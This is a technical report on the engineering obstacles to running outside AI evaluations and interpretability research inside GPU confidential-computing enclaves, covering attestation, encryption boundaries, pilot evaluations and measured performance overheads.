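# Engineering obstacles to running frontier-scale AI research inside confidential computing

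## What is confidential computing, and what would researchers run in it?

Confidential computing lets a program run on someone else's machine while preventing the machine's owner from reading its data or altering its code. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks. Confidential computing extends this protection to what the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, calls data in use, which is the contents of memory while a processor works on them. The hardware also signs a report of the software it has loaded, so that a remote user can check what is running before sending it secrets.

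In AI research, the secret to protect is usually a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model. A developer cannot recall a copy once it has leaked, so outside researchers mostly get a chat interface or an API. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access, where the researcher sends prompts and reads outputs. Its grey-box level adds a limited view of the model's internals and fine-tuning on the researcher's own data. White-box access exposes everything the model computes, including the gradients used in training.

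Prompting alone misses a lot because the space of possible inputs is far too large to sample well. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) and backdoors (behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off). Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had already argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to study model internals to uncover latent risks. But developers also have reason to be cautious. Researchers have worked out a model's internal dimensions from the probabilities it returned, and activations and gradients make reverse engineering even easier. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company Tinfoil hosts confidential workloads, add in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of the weights can be sensitive.

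The researcher may also need to keep something secret, such as test questions, which lose their value if a model has trained on them. Google DeepMind (2026) gave this reason in August for testing a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks inside a sealed environment. Confidential computing could in principle protect both parties' secrets. Charnock and colleagues list it among the tools that might make deeper access safe, but say these tools probably have to become more efficient on large computations and less burdensome to operate.

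### How a session starts

An ordinary cloud server runs many virtual machines, each with its own operating system, under a hypervisor that can read all of their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) prevent the hypervisor from doing this. The CPU gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key, and circuitry in the memory controller encrypts whatever the machine writes to memory and decrypts whatever it reads back (Gu, Valdez et al., *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026). NVIDIA's confidential mode for GPUs, or CC mode, works only with such a virtual machine. People in the field call the two together an enclave.

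*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the order of events on the GPU side. Gu and colleagues reconstructed many of the details by instrumenting NVIDIA's drivers on an H100.

1. The operator switches the GPU to CC mode. The setting takes effect only after a reset.
2. The GPU boots, checking NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it.
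3. The hypervisor starts the confidential virtual machine with the GPU attached. The CPU hardware records a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software it loads.
4. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU carry out a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a way for two parties to agree on a secret over a line that others can read. They derive all further keys from that secret. The list that Gu and colleagues give for an H100 adds up to 44, with different keys for different directions and kinds of traffic.
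5. The GPU proves its identity and state. A verifier checks a chain of certificates from a key burned into the chip up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate has been revoked. It then fetches a signed report with 64 measurement records and compares them with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware.
6. Only now will the GPU accept programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform.

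Step 5 is the GPU's half of attestation. An outsider also needs the CPU's half, a signed report on the virtual machine, which is the half that covers the operating system and the research software.

Up to this point, the developer has not released any secrets. The weights can be stored encrypted on the server's disk, with the key in a key management service elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how such a service can permit decryption only when the request comes from an enclave with a valid attestation. Software in the virtual machine then decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for transfer to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival. The researcher's connection is set up in a similar way. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype for private chat with a model on a confidential H100. The user's laptop generates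 a fresh key pair and agrees on a shared secret with the enclave before attestation takes place. When the session ends, the system clears the GPU's state before shutting down the virtual machine.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is safe. This matters for research because code inside the enclave handles the weights unencrypted, and a script that prints them would still pass attestation. Someone acting for the developer therefore has to read the code before it runs, and there must be controls on what leaves the enclave. A design for outside evaluators by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, includes both access controls and limits on exported data. The research organisation RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for weights that need protection from state-backed thieves, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite its condition that the code in the enclave be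 specified in advance, audited and signed. Research code changes daily, and every change to the measured software changes its hash. The developer learns little from a hash unless someone can rebuild the same software from its source and get the same value.

### What the hardware encrypts and what it leaves in the clear

The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory. Data moving between the CPU and GPU over PCIe (the standard connection inside a server) is also encrypted, and it passes through bounce buffers, which are areas of shared host memory that hold only ciphertext. Blackwell GPUs encrypt traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, but Hopper GPUs do not, even when a mode called Protected PCIe places all eight GPUs of a server in one enclave.

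The memory in the GPU's package holds code and data in plaintext because, according to Gu and colleagues, the GPU can't process them otherwise. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) is therefore imprecise in describing weights as encrypted in GPU memory too. A firewall protects them there by stopping the host from reading the memory. Gu and colleagues tested a related part of this barrier by reading every address in an H100's control registers, as a hostile host might. CC mode reduced the share of reads that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%. Because the chip never has to decrypt its own working memory, CC mode barely slows the arithmetic. The slowdown comes where data or commands cross an encrypted boundary.

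NVIDIA does not promise protection against a host that cuts the power or the network, or against sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the memory inside. The second exclusion matters to a developer worried about a hostile state with physical access to the server. The encryption of the CPU-GPU link is also incomplete. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable, and that the timing of some control transfers could reveal their size. They could not assess the path that CUDA programs themselves use, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed-source. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system.

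NVIDIA has announced CC mode for three generations of data-centre GPU:

- **Hopper (H100, H200).** NVIDIA introduced the feature with the H100, opening early access in July 2023 and general access for single-GPU enclaves with CUDA 12.4. An H100 of the kind Gu and colleagues tested has 80 GB of memory, so the largest models need many of them, and the plaintext NVLink then comes into play.
- **Blackwell (B200, B300).** This generation encrypts NVLink for enclaves of up to eight GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory on each B200. The hardware can also encrypt the CPU-GPU link directly, without bounce buffers, if the CPU supports it, though Nertney and Mandakolathur in August 2025 still presented that as a future option.
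- **Rubin.** The enclave grows from a server to a rack: VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including the whole of NVLink. NVIDIA describes the rack as in full production.

### The research workloads

Scoring prompts is the least demanding task for the machine. The researcher submits test questions and collects the answers, or the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Evaluators already do this through ordinary interfaces, and an enclave would mainly keep the questions private and prove which model answered.

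Researchers also read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token at each layer, to search for internal representations of things like honesty or lying. In steering, they change these numbers while the model runs, often by adding a fixed vector at one layer, and watch how the output changes. Both reading and steering depend on hooks, which are small pieces of code attached to a layer.

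Gradients measure how much a small change in an input or an internal number would change the result. Software computes them by running the model forwards and then working backwards through its layers. Researchers can use them to search systematically for a harmful input or internal state instead of guessing.

A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations. It learns to rebuild each set of activations using only a handful of its very large number of units. Researchers hope that each unit will correspond to a concept a person can recognise. The original model's weights stay fixed, but it has to produce an enormous number of activations as training data.

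Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on new data. Evaluators use it to bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, which gives a better estimate of what a determined misuser could get the model to do. Charnock and colleagues rank access by how far it reaches into the model, so they class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, a level below full gradients, but it places the heaviest demands on the hardware.

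Asad and Grunseid trace the costs of CC mode on an eight-GPU B200 server to particular encrypted boundaries. Sorted along those lines, with memory and developer tools added, the six workloads look roughly like this:

| Workload | CPU-GPU link | GPU-GPU links | Memory | Developer tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring prompts | Light, if the software batches its commands | Busy when each layer is split across GPUs, above all with long prompts and short answers | Weights, plus a cache for text in progress | Standard serving software |
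| Reading activations | Heavy: many separate commands, and data copied out | As for scoring | Extra buffers, then disk space | Hooks that researchers keep rewriting |
| Steering activations | Heavy in commands, light in data | As for scoring | Little extra | Hooks, and checks that the change took effect |
| Taking gradients | More commands, for the backward pass | Busy in both directions through the model | Activations held until the backward pass | A training framework |
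| Training sparse autoencoders | Heavy if activations pass through CPU memory or disk | Depends on how the second network is split | Very large stores of activations | Profilers, to keep the pipeline fast |
| Fine-tuning | Light between steps, heavy when saving weights | Heaviest: GPUs combine gradients at every step | Gradients and optimiser state beside the weights | Profilers and debuggers for long jobs |

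The workloads in the second and third rows load the CPU-GPU link because they use hooks written in Python. Serving programs normally record the commands for a whole step as a CUDA graph and replay them at once, but Python hooks do not run during a replay. The usual remedy is to turn the recording off, after which the CPU sends each command across the encrypted link separately. Fine-tuning instead loads the links between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid report an overhead of 10 to 13% for training on eight B200s and attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

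The last column concerns what a researcher can see, regardless of speed. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that full CC mode disables the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Researchers who only score prompts may never notice, but someone trying to find out why a sparse autoencoder trains at half the expected speed will immediately find that the counters are missing.

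Published designs have mostly addressed the first row. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list interpretability research and fine-tuning as relevant uses of confidential computing, but leave both out to focus on inference, which means running a finished model. They also leave out the security of the connections between accelerators, which any model too large for one GPU depends on.

### Two ways of stating the overhead

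Overhead is how much CC mode slows a job compared with running the same job without it. Authors report it in two ways that are easy to confuse, either as the extra time the job takes or as throughput lost, meaning how much less work the machine finishes in an hour. If CC mode adds a fraction *a* to the running time, the fraction of throughput lost is *a* / (1 + *a*).

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that a run with interpretability hooks took 1.567 seconds without CC mode and 2.168 seconds with it, or 38% longer. At that speed, the machine completes 1.567 / 2.168, or 72%, as much work in the same time, so throughput falls by about 28%.

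Asad and Grunseid mostly measure throughput. In one of their tests, an unpatched serving program running a small model on a single B200 fell from 11,137 tokens per second to 6,805, a loss of 39%. The same output therefore takes 64% more time, so the 39% is not directly comparable to the 38% from McCann-Sayles and Verma.

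## What have outside researchers run in an enclave so far?

Outside evaluators have used enclaves mainly to score prompts, on models that fit on a single GPU. The best-documented trials are a rehearsal by the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic in 2024 and two evaluations of a Google model in 2026. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software for all three.

That software is PySyft, an open-source Python library for querying data that its owner will not hand over. A researcher sends code to the owner and, if the owner approves it, receives the answer but learns nothing else about the owner's systems. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early use at the video platform Dailymotion, where outside researchers checked whether the recommendation algorithm disproportionately favoured highly suggestive videos and found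 that it did not. Dailymotion could host that study on its own server because all the secret information belonged to Dailymotion. When a government institute tests a developer's model with secret questions, neither side wants to put its secret on a machine the other controls. OpenMined's solution was to put both the model and the questions in an enclave that neither side can look into.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

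The 2024 partners used GPT-2, a public model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's non-public models, and five rows of CAMEL Biology, a public question-and-answer dataset, in place of the institute's confidential test material. Even the largest version of GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, takes up only about 3 GB at two bytes per parameter, a small fraction of an H100's memory.

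*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the session. Anthropic and the institute each set up a small cluster of ordinary servers, where PySyft held the asset and a mock of it. The mock had the same format but invented content, so a researcher could write and debug evaluation code without seeing the original. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an H100 and an AMD CPU using SEV-SNP. Connecting the three sites required changes to firewall rules, which both ends had to approve. Staff on each side then read and signed all the code that would run, and could check the enclave's attestation through services that NVIDIA and Microsoft operate. The model and the questions then moved into the enclave over encrypted connections, and the code ran. The results went to the researcher who had started the job, and the enclave shut down.

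With everyone on a single call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the code and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. Trask and colleagues attribute the 71 seconds to immature software and put the enclave's own overhead at under 5%, a figure they cite from elsewhere. They report no run of the same job outside an enclave, so the enclave's overhead in this trial can't be calculated. They also planned to judge the trial by how long each organisation took to approve taking part, but they don't report those times.

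Beers and Toner described the same trial in February 2025 under the heading "Evaluating Frontier Models with the UK AI Safety Institute". They state that both the model and the dataset were public, but someone skimming could easily conclude from the heading that the partners had tested a frontier model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from August 2026, gives the same facts and states more bluntly that the 2024 trial did not reach the central milestone of two organisations protecting really confidential assets.

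The accounts differ more on how much work remained. Beers and Toner concluded that the foundational research was done and that reaching the largest models would take significant engineering. The people who ran the trial thought more research was needed, and warned that in a cluster of GPU enclaves, the timing of messages between GPUs could leak proprietary information about the model. In the trial, the outside researcher could also see GPT-2's entire architecture, which was harmless because GPT-2 is public, but the same access to an unreleased model would be a serious disclosure.

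*Attestable Audits* (2025), a separate academic project, built a prototype that runs safety benchmarks on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines without a GPU. It uses enclaves for proof as much as for secrecy, because attestation lets readers of a safety score check which software produced it. The protocol would also work on the Intel and AMD systems that NVIDIA's CC mode relies on.

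### A Gemini model on one H100

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the model's weights and the evaluators' prompts were both real secrets. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

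The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first test, using prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private set of prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in a Singaporean context. Trask and colleagues describe this second test only briefly.

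The AVERI evaluation ran on Google Cloud's a3-highgpu-1g machine, which has one H100 with 80 GB of memory, and used Intel's TDX to protect the CPU side. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave, where its own serving software ran the model. That software communicated over Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without going through a network. AVERI encrypted and decrypted the prompts and answers, and its own staff judged the answers.

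AVERI therefore received the model's full replies, much as a paying customer would through an API. Deciding what could leave the enclave was fairly easy, because Google already sells text from its models and revealed little by releasing the replies. Activations reveal far more about a model, so the two sides would have to negotiate over every export of them.

Both OpenMined and the technical report call Flash-Lite "frontier-class", which is generous. Google's report, *Gemini 2.5*, counts models of Flash size and below as the smaller models in the series, which Google trained by distillation, that is, on the outputs of a larger model. By May 2026, three months before the announcement, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) had given Gemini 3.1 Pro as an example of a frontier model. The hardware also puts a rough limit on Flash-Lite's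 size. At two bytes per parameter, 80 GB holds at most 40 billion parameters, and serving software needs some of that space for the text it is processing.

The pilot established that a large company's security, legal and engineering staff would put proprietary weights into such a system and let an outsider's hidden prompts run against them. It provides almost no evidence about performance, because Trask and colleagues don't report running times, the number of prompts, scores or staff hours. They do state that the system operates with "less than 5% compute overhead", but their source is an NVIDIA blog post from 2023, the year confidential computing on the H100 entered early access. The figure may well hold for some workloads, but Asad and Grunseid's unpatched serving program lost 39% of its throughput on a newer GPU, so 5% is not a safe assumption for software that nobody has timed.

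### How blind was Google?

AVERI still had to trust Google, the company it was hiding its prompts from, on several points. Flash-Lite depends on some proprietary Google code, and the team judged that running the model on open-source components alone was too much work for the project. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted that some of the code in the enclave would go uninspected. The enclave's operating system is open-source and outsiders have validated the process for building it, but they cannot rebuild a particular version and get the same hash, because each build requires private signing keys as an input. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

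This matters more if AVERI wanted protection against deliberate cheating than against accidents. Test questions can end up in training data by accident, for example through a log that somebody forgot to exclude. The enclave protects well against this, because the host machine never holds the prompts in readable form and a company that wants to avoid accidents has no reason to defeat its own safeguards. A developer determined to cheat would be much harder to stop, because it would control the data centre, the uninspected code and the attestation service. It would still have to tamper with the system, whereas an API delivers every prompt to the developer in plain text.

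Google's exposure was smaller, since the weights stayed on its own cloud throughout. Trask and colleagues list the proprietary code and the attestation service among the things to improve. The code looks harder to fix than the attestation service. Developers write custom inference code to make their models run efficiently, and if Google could not readily replace it for one of its smallest models, doing so for a flagship is unlikely to be easier.

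### What participants found difficult

Participants in the 2024 call complained mostly that PySyft was hard to understand. It showed them a lot of technical detail, and they asked for something simpler, like the lock icon that browsers use to indicate a secure connection. Few people who rely on that icon could explain the certificates behind it. The 2026 team still described such an icon as a long-term goal.

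*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a portfolio page by a designer who led OpenMined's work on a related platform, draws on interviews with people at non-profits, AI labs and universities between 2021 and 2023. The designer found that collaborations struggled even when the enclave worked as intended. People were unsure how the system would enforce the policies they had agreed on, and could not tell what its low-level guarantees meant for them. This is weak evidence, because the page does not give the number of interviews and the designer had a stake in the product, but it matches what the pilot participants said.

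The 2026 team goes further and argues that the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, rather than the hardware's overhead. They cite the 2024 trial, in which people spent about 27 minutes on a job that took the machine 71 seconds. But that job was only five questions to GPT-2, so almost any approval process would have taken longer than the computation.

Approval takes roughly the same time for small and large jobs, but the time encryption adds grows with the job. If CC mode adds 5% to a job that would otherwise run for ten hours, the researcher loses half an hour, about as long as approval took in 2024. If it adds 38%, as in the run with interpretability hooks that McCann-Sayles and Verma timed, the researcher loses nearly four hours. The hardware can therefore easily become the bottleneck again for long jobs. The pilots do not address Charnock and colleagues'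 call for greater efficiency on large computations.

Approvals also take more staff time when the research code keeps changing. An evaluator can have one script approved and run it on thousands of prompts, but someone exploring a model's activations might rewrite the script twenty times in a day. At 27 minutes per approval, staff from both organisations would have to meet for nine hours.

### What developers would have to agree to

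Usability also depends on how much access a developer is willing to give. In a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they worry about security, and evaluators then lack the information they need to do their work properly. RUSI held three online workshops on the subject between October and December 2025, and the team consulted 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier labs. Google, which later hosted the Gemini pilot, supported the project.

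As a solution, they propose a matrix of six types of access against seven categories of risk. The types of access start with querying a model and extend to its internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. The risks include model theft, accidental exposure and the bypassing of a model's safety training. An enclave makes the weights much harder to steal but offers hardly any protection against some other risks. For example, an evaluator who discovers a working jailbreak inside the enclave still knows it after the session ends. The proposed safeguards therefore include procedures and contracts as well as technical measures, and they divide responsibility between developers and evaluators.

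On that scale, AVERI and the Singapore institute used the shallowest type of access, which outsiders already have plenty of without an enclave. Hurel and colleagues note that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The institute's enclave trial in the same period used GPT-2.

### From one GPU to a full server

Trask and colleagues list several kinds of test that require direct access to the weights, including probing activations, steering a model's internal representations and auditing the probabilities it assigns to individual tokens. They add that usually only people with close ties to a developer, such as its own employees, get that access. An enclave would make the most difference for these tests, because ordinary APIs seldom allow them. The published accounts of the pilots include none of them. McCann-Sayles and Verma did run hooks inside an enclave, but as suppliers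 rather than outside researchers.

The models also differ greatly in size. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to grow beyond trillions of parameters. One trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB at one byte each. Holding them would require thirteen H100s of the kind used in the Gemini pilot, but a standard server has eight. Eight B200s, with 183 GB each, could hold the weights and leave about 460 GB free, which white-box work would quickly start to use up.

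Flash-Lite ran entirely on one GPU, so the pilot did not have to send partial results between GPUs. A model that needs all of a server's GPUs depends on such exchanges, and on an H100 server they cross NVLink unencrypted. The 2024 team's worry about timing leaks also arises from these exchanges. The same team listed practical questions about running many GPUs for two organisations: how to schedule large jobs, track their progress and agree on who pays.

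Trask and colleagues say their next milestone is clusters of many H100 or B200 servers with encrypted connections, plus software that would let a researcher run experiments without learning the model's architecture.

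## Why does encryption slow a GPU whose arithmetic is unaffected?

CC mode barely affects a GPU's arithmetic, but it can slow a program that runs a language model on that GPU by a quarter. Yin and Wang (2026) measured both effects on an NVIDIA B300 in *The Serialized Bridge*. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's computation, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications that never involved the CPU took only 0.12% longer. A test of the GPU's own memory ran 9% slower, which they don't explain. When the same GPU answered many requests at once, throughput fell by 13 to 27%. The loss arises between calculations, because the GPU takes its instructions from the CPU and CC mode slows each exchange between them.

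Most of the detailed measurements come from companies that benefit if the overhead looks small. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and Phala (where Yin and Wang work), Tinfoil and Confidential.ai (where Asad and Grunseid work) sell or promote services that run on them. It helps that a few outside teams have also measured the overhead and that the companies disagree about its causes.

### One token's round trip

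A serving program is the software that feeds prompts to a model and returns its answers. It works in two phases. In prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt in one burst. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. With the weights already in GPU memory, one decode step goes like this:

1. The CPU copies a few kilobytes of bookkeeping to the GPU, such as which requests are active.
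2. The CPU launches the model's kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU. One step can need hundreds of launches.
3. The GPU runs the kernels and picks the next token.
4. The GPU copies the token back to the CPU. There the scheduler, the part of the serving program that decides what to run next, adds it to the answer and prepares another step.

The computation stays inside the GPU, but everything else crosses the PCIe link. Outside an enclave, the GPU fetches commands and data directly from the computer's main memory, without occupying the CPU. In CC mode it can't, because a confidential virtual machine's memory is closed to outside devices (a standard called TDISP is meant to change this). Instead, software on the CPU encrypts the data and puts the result in the bounce buffer. Circuits in the GPU called copy engines collect it and decrypt it into the GPU's protected memory. For the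 return trip, the copy engines encrypt and the CPU decrypts. Gu and colleagues found that each channel also keeps a counter that goes up with every message, so an old message fails the integrity check if the host sends it again.

Encryption itself takes up very little of a decode step. It used only 0.5% of CPU time when Asad and Grunseid generated text on a B200, because little data was moving. The slowdown comes from delays that don't depend on the amount of data. Each launch takes longer, and the CPU has to wait for copies that would normally run in the background.

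### The price of a launch

Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program to time individual launches on a B200 without serving software. A launch took 3.45 microseconds without CC mode and 15.7 with it. Waiting for the GPU to finish took the same time in both modes. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports a similar ratio for Tinfoil on a B300, where a launch went from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. On Hopper GPUs, the time only doubled.

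Nobody outside NVIDIA knows exactly where the extra time goes. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to an encrypted command channel to the GPU's control processor. But Gu and colleagues traced the traffic on an H100 and found that this processor communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel driver. CUDA programs launch work through a separate, closed-source driver, and Gu and colleagues infer that the commands go to a different security processor on the GPU. This makes Asad and Grunseid's explanation doubtful, although their timings don't depend on it. Verma and Drean observed that most of the delay came from preparation before the encryption, and they couldn't explain it either.

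An extra 12 microseconds per launch adds up over a decode step. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on one B200 using vLLM, an open-source serving program. It handled eight requests at once, so each step produced eight tokens. Without CC mode, it generated 1,772 tokens per second, or 4.51 milliseconds per step. With CC mode, it generated 1,179 tokens per second, or 6.79 milliseconds per step, so each step took 50% longer and throughput fell by 33%. At about 12 microseconds each, around 185 launches would account for the 2.28-millisecond difference.

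Asad and Grunseid got the number 185 by dividing the total delay by the delay per launch, so it isn't the successful prediction the paper presents it as. To test it, they would have had to count the launches separately. The number is still plausible, because in this run vLLM didn't record the whole step as one CUDA graph. It split the recording at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, so the CPU had to launch the pieces one by one.

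A synthetic test gives better evidence that launches matter. Asad and Grunseid built a skeleton of a language model with 36 layers, each with five matrix multiplications, plus an output layer. That makes 181 launches per step, and they knew this number in advance. They ran the skeleton in eager mode, where the CPU launches each kernel separately, and then with the entire step recorded as a single CUDA graph:

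| Mode | Step without CC mode | Step with CC mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The arithmetic was the same in both rows, but replacing 181 commands with one removed nearly all of the penalty. The estimate of 12 microseconds per launch is too low for this test, because CC mode added 3,714 microseconds to the eager-mode step, or about 20 per launch. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 as a floor, and they measured about 31 when the GPU belonged to an eight-GPU enclave.

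Eager mode is slow even without encryption. On the real vLLM server, turning off CUDA graphs cut throughput from 1,772 to 246 tokens per second without CC mode, and turning on CC mode then reduced it to 127. A researcher whose tools require eager mode would therefore get about one-fourteenth of the speed under CC mode that a server with CUDA graphs and no CC mode provides, though most of that loss comes from eager mode itself. Verma and Drean found that on vLLM, eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to the extra decode time that CC mode causes.

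### How an asynchronous copy becomes a wait

Modern serving programs are designed to keep the GPU busy by preparing the next step while the current one is running. This depends on asynchronous copies, in which the scheduler requests the new token from the GPU and continues with other work while the token arrives in the background.

In CC mode, the same request, which is supposed to return at once, can block until the copy is finished. The GPU can't write into the virtual machine's private memory, so the CPU has to take part in the transfer. The scheduler can't prepare anything while it waits, so the GPU finishes its step and sits idle until the scheduler catches up. This happens for every token, even though each copy moves only a few bytes.

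Asad and Grunseid use this to explain why SGLang, another open-source serving program, lost 39% of its throughput when they ran it unpatched with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. With fewer simultaneous requests, the loss was about 34%. At the highest load, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, and its power consumption fell from 687 to 543 watts, as expected if the GPU was waiting.

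Running several copies side by side doesn't help either, because with CC mode on, copies from the same program effectively go through one at a time. Programmers can normally overlap copies by putting them into separate queues, called streams. Yin and Wang sent 32-byte copies from a B300 back to the CPU, first through one stream and then through sixteen. The average time per copy fell from 17 to 13 microseconds without CC mode, but stayed at about 40 with it.

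The remedy is a fairly small software change in which a separate worker thread requests the token and waits for it while the scheduler continues. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists this among its fixes for SGLang, along with wider use of CUDA graphs and a replacement for GPU timers that CC mode disables. On a B200 with these changes, Asad and Grunseid measured a difference of less than 1% with up to 32 simultaneous requests. When they varied the lengths of prompts and answers, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

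However, Asad and Grunseid ran the patched test with a different model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B. It is nine times the size of the model that lost 39%, so each step takes longer and a fixed delay matters less. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from the change of model. They also report that the patches reduced the time per token on a single-GPU server from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. That is close to the 5.48 milliseconds that Qwen3-8B needed without CC mode, but they don't say which model the server ran. The patches probably remove most of the penalty, but to confirm this, they would have needed to test the same model before and after patching and list all the settings.

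Nemotron-3-Super-120B was also tested. SGLang has to turn overlap off for this model because it keeps a running internal state that must be updated before the next step can begin. Without the worker thread, the model lost only 1.7 to 2.8% of its performance.

### Launches or waits?

Yin and Wang attributed vLLM's slowdown to a different cause, small copies to the GPU for which the program allocated fresh memory each time. When they ran Qwen3.6-27B on a B300 with 128 simultaneous requests, confidential computing reduced throughput by 26%, from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second. They ruled out kernel launches as the cause because turning off CUDA graphs slowed the server equally with and without confidential computing. Profiling showed that the 1,138 small copies took 44 times as long as usual and accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost.

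Despite this evidence, a patch that reused the memory brought no improvement. Changing a setting to stop vLLM from preparing the next step while it collects the current token did help. Throughput in CC mode rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, recovering 57% of the loss relative to an ordinary server with default settings, which reached 4,522. With the setting changed on both servers, they differed by only about 1%. The profiler had apparently shown where the program was waiting, but the wait occurred because vLLM tried to overlap copies that CC mode forces into a queue.

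The size of the recovery is less certain than the mechanism. In another series of runs with the same number of requests, the setting recovered only 22% of the loss, and with 512 requests it recovered nothing. Yin and Wang had limited time with the B300, and most of their figures come from single runs. They also tried the worker-thread approach on vLLM, which raised throughput at 512 requests from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 on the ordinary server. The patch therefore closed about half of the gap. They describe it as closing up to 92%, but that figure is the patched server's speed as a share of the ordinary server's.

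Launches and waits could both matter, at different loads. With eight requests, Asad and Grunseid's decode step took 4.51 milliseconds, so an extra 2.28 milliseconds is about half as much again. With 128 requests, Yin and Wang's took 21.5 milliseconds and CC mode added 8.7, far more than the 2.2 milliseconds that 185 launches would add at 12 microseconds each. Asad and Grunseid also explain vLLM's 50% slowdown inconsistently. They first attribute it to launches, then cite it as an example of what happens without the worker thread. They can't separate the two causes with their data because they didn't count the launches.

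NVIDIA considers launch delays the larger factor in many cases and recommends fixing both. An evaluator who scores a fixed set of prompts can fix both by using a patched serving program and sending many prompts at once. This is harder for someone who tries one prompt at a time and changes the software between attempts.

### When the fast path becomes the slow one

CC mode also reverses a standard piece of advice about large transfers. Programmers usually speed these up by pinning memory, which means locking it in place so that the GPU can fetch from it directly. With the direct route closed, pinning loses its purpose. Verma and Drean measured transfers to a B300:

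| Type of CPU memory | Without CC mode | With CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| Ordinary | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |

Pinned memory predictably loses its advantage for transfers in CC mode, but it's less clear why it becomes slower than ordinary memory. Verma and Drean suspect that NVIDIA hasn't optimised pinned memory for this mode. NVIDIA's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, now uses ordinary memory for some of these transfers.

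Adding CPU threads doesn't help, because about one CPU core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 10.2 GB/s with one thread and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. Yin and Wang raised the rate on a B300 from about 11 to 34 GB/s by running several programs, each with its own connection to the GPU. The limit already existed on Hopper GPUs, since an H200 with a single connection reached about 10 GB/s.

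Decode moves too little data for this to matter much, but it does matter when a serving program moves a conversation's cache out to CPU memory and later brings it back. Yin and Wang found that the wait for the first token then rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Changing the same vLLM setting as before reduced it to 413 milliseconds, because the large transfer no longer had to compete with the scheduler's small ones.

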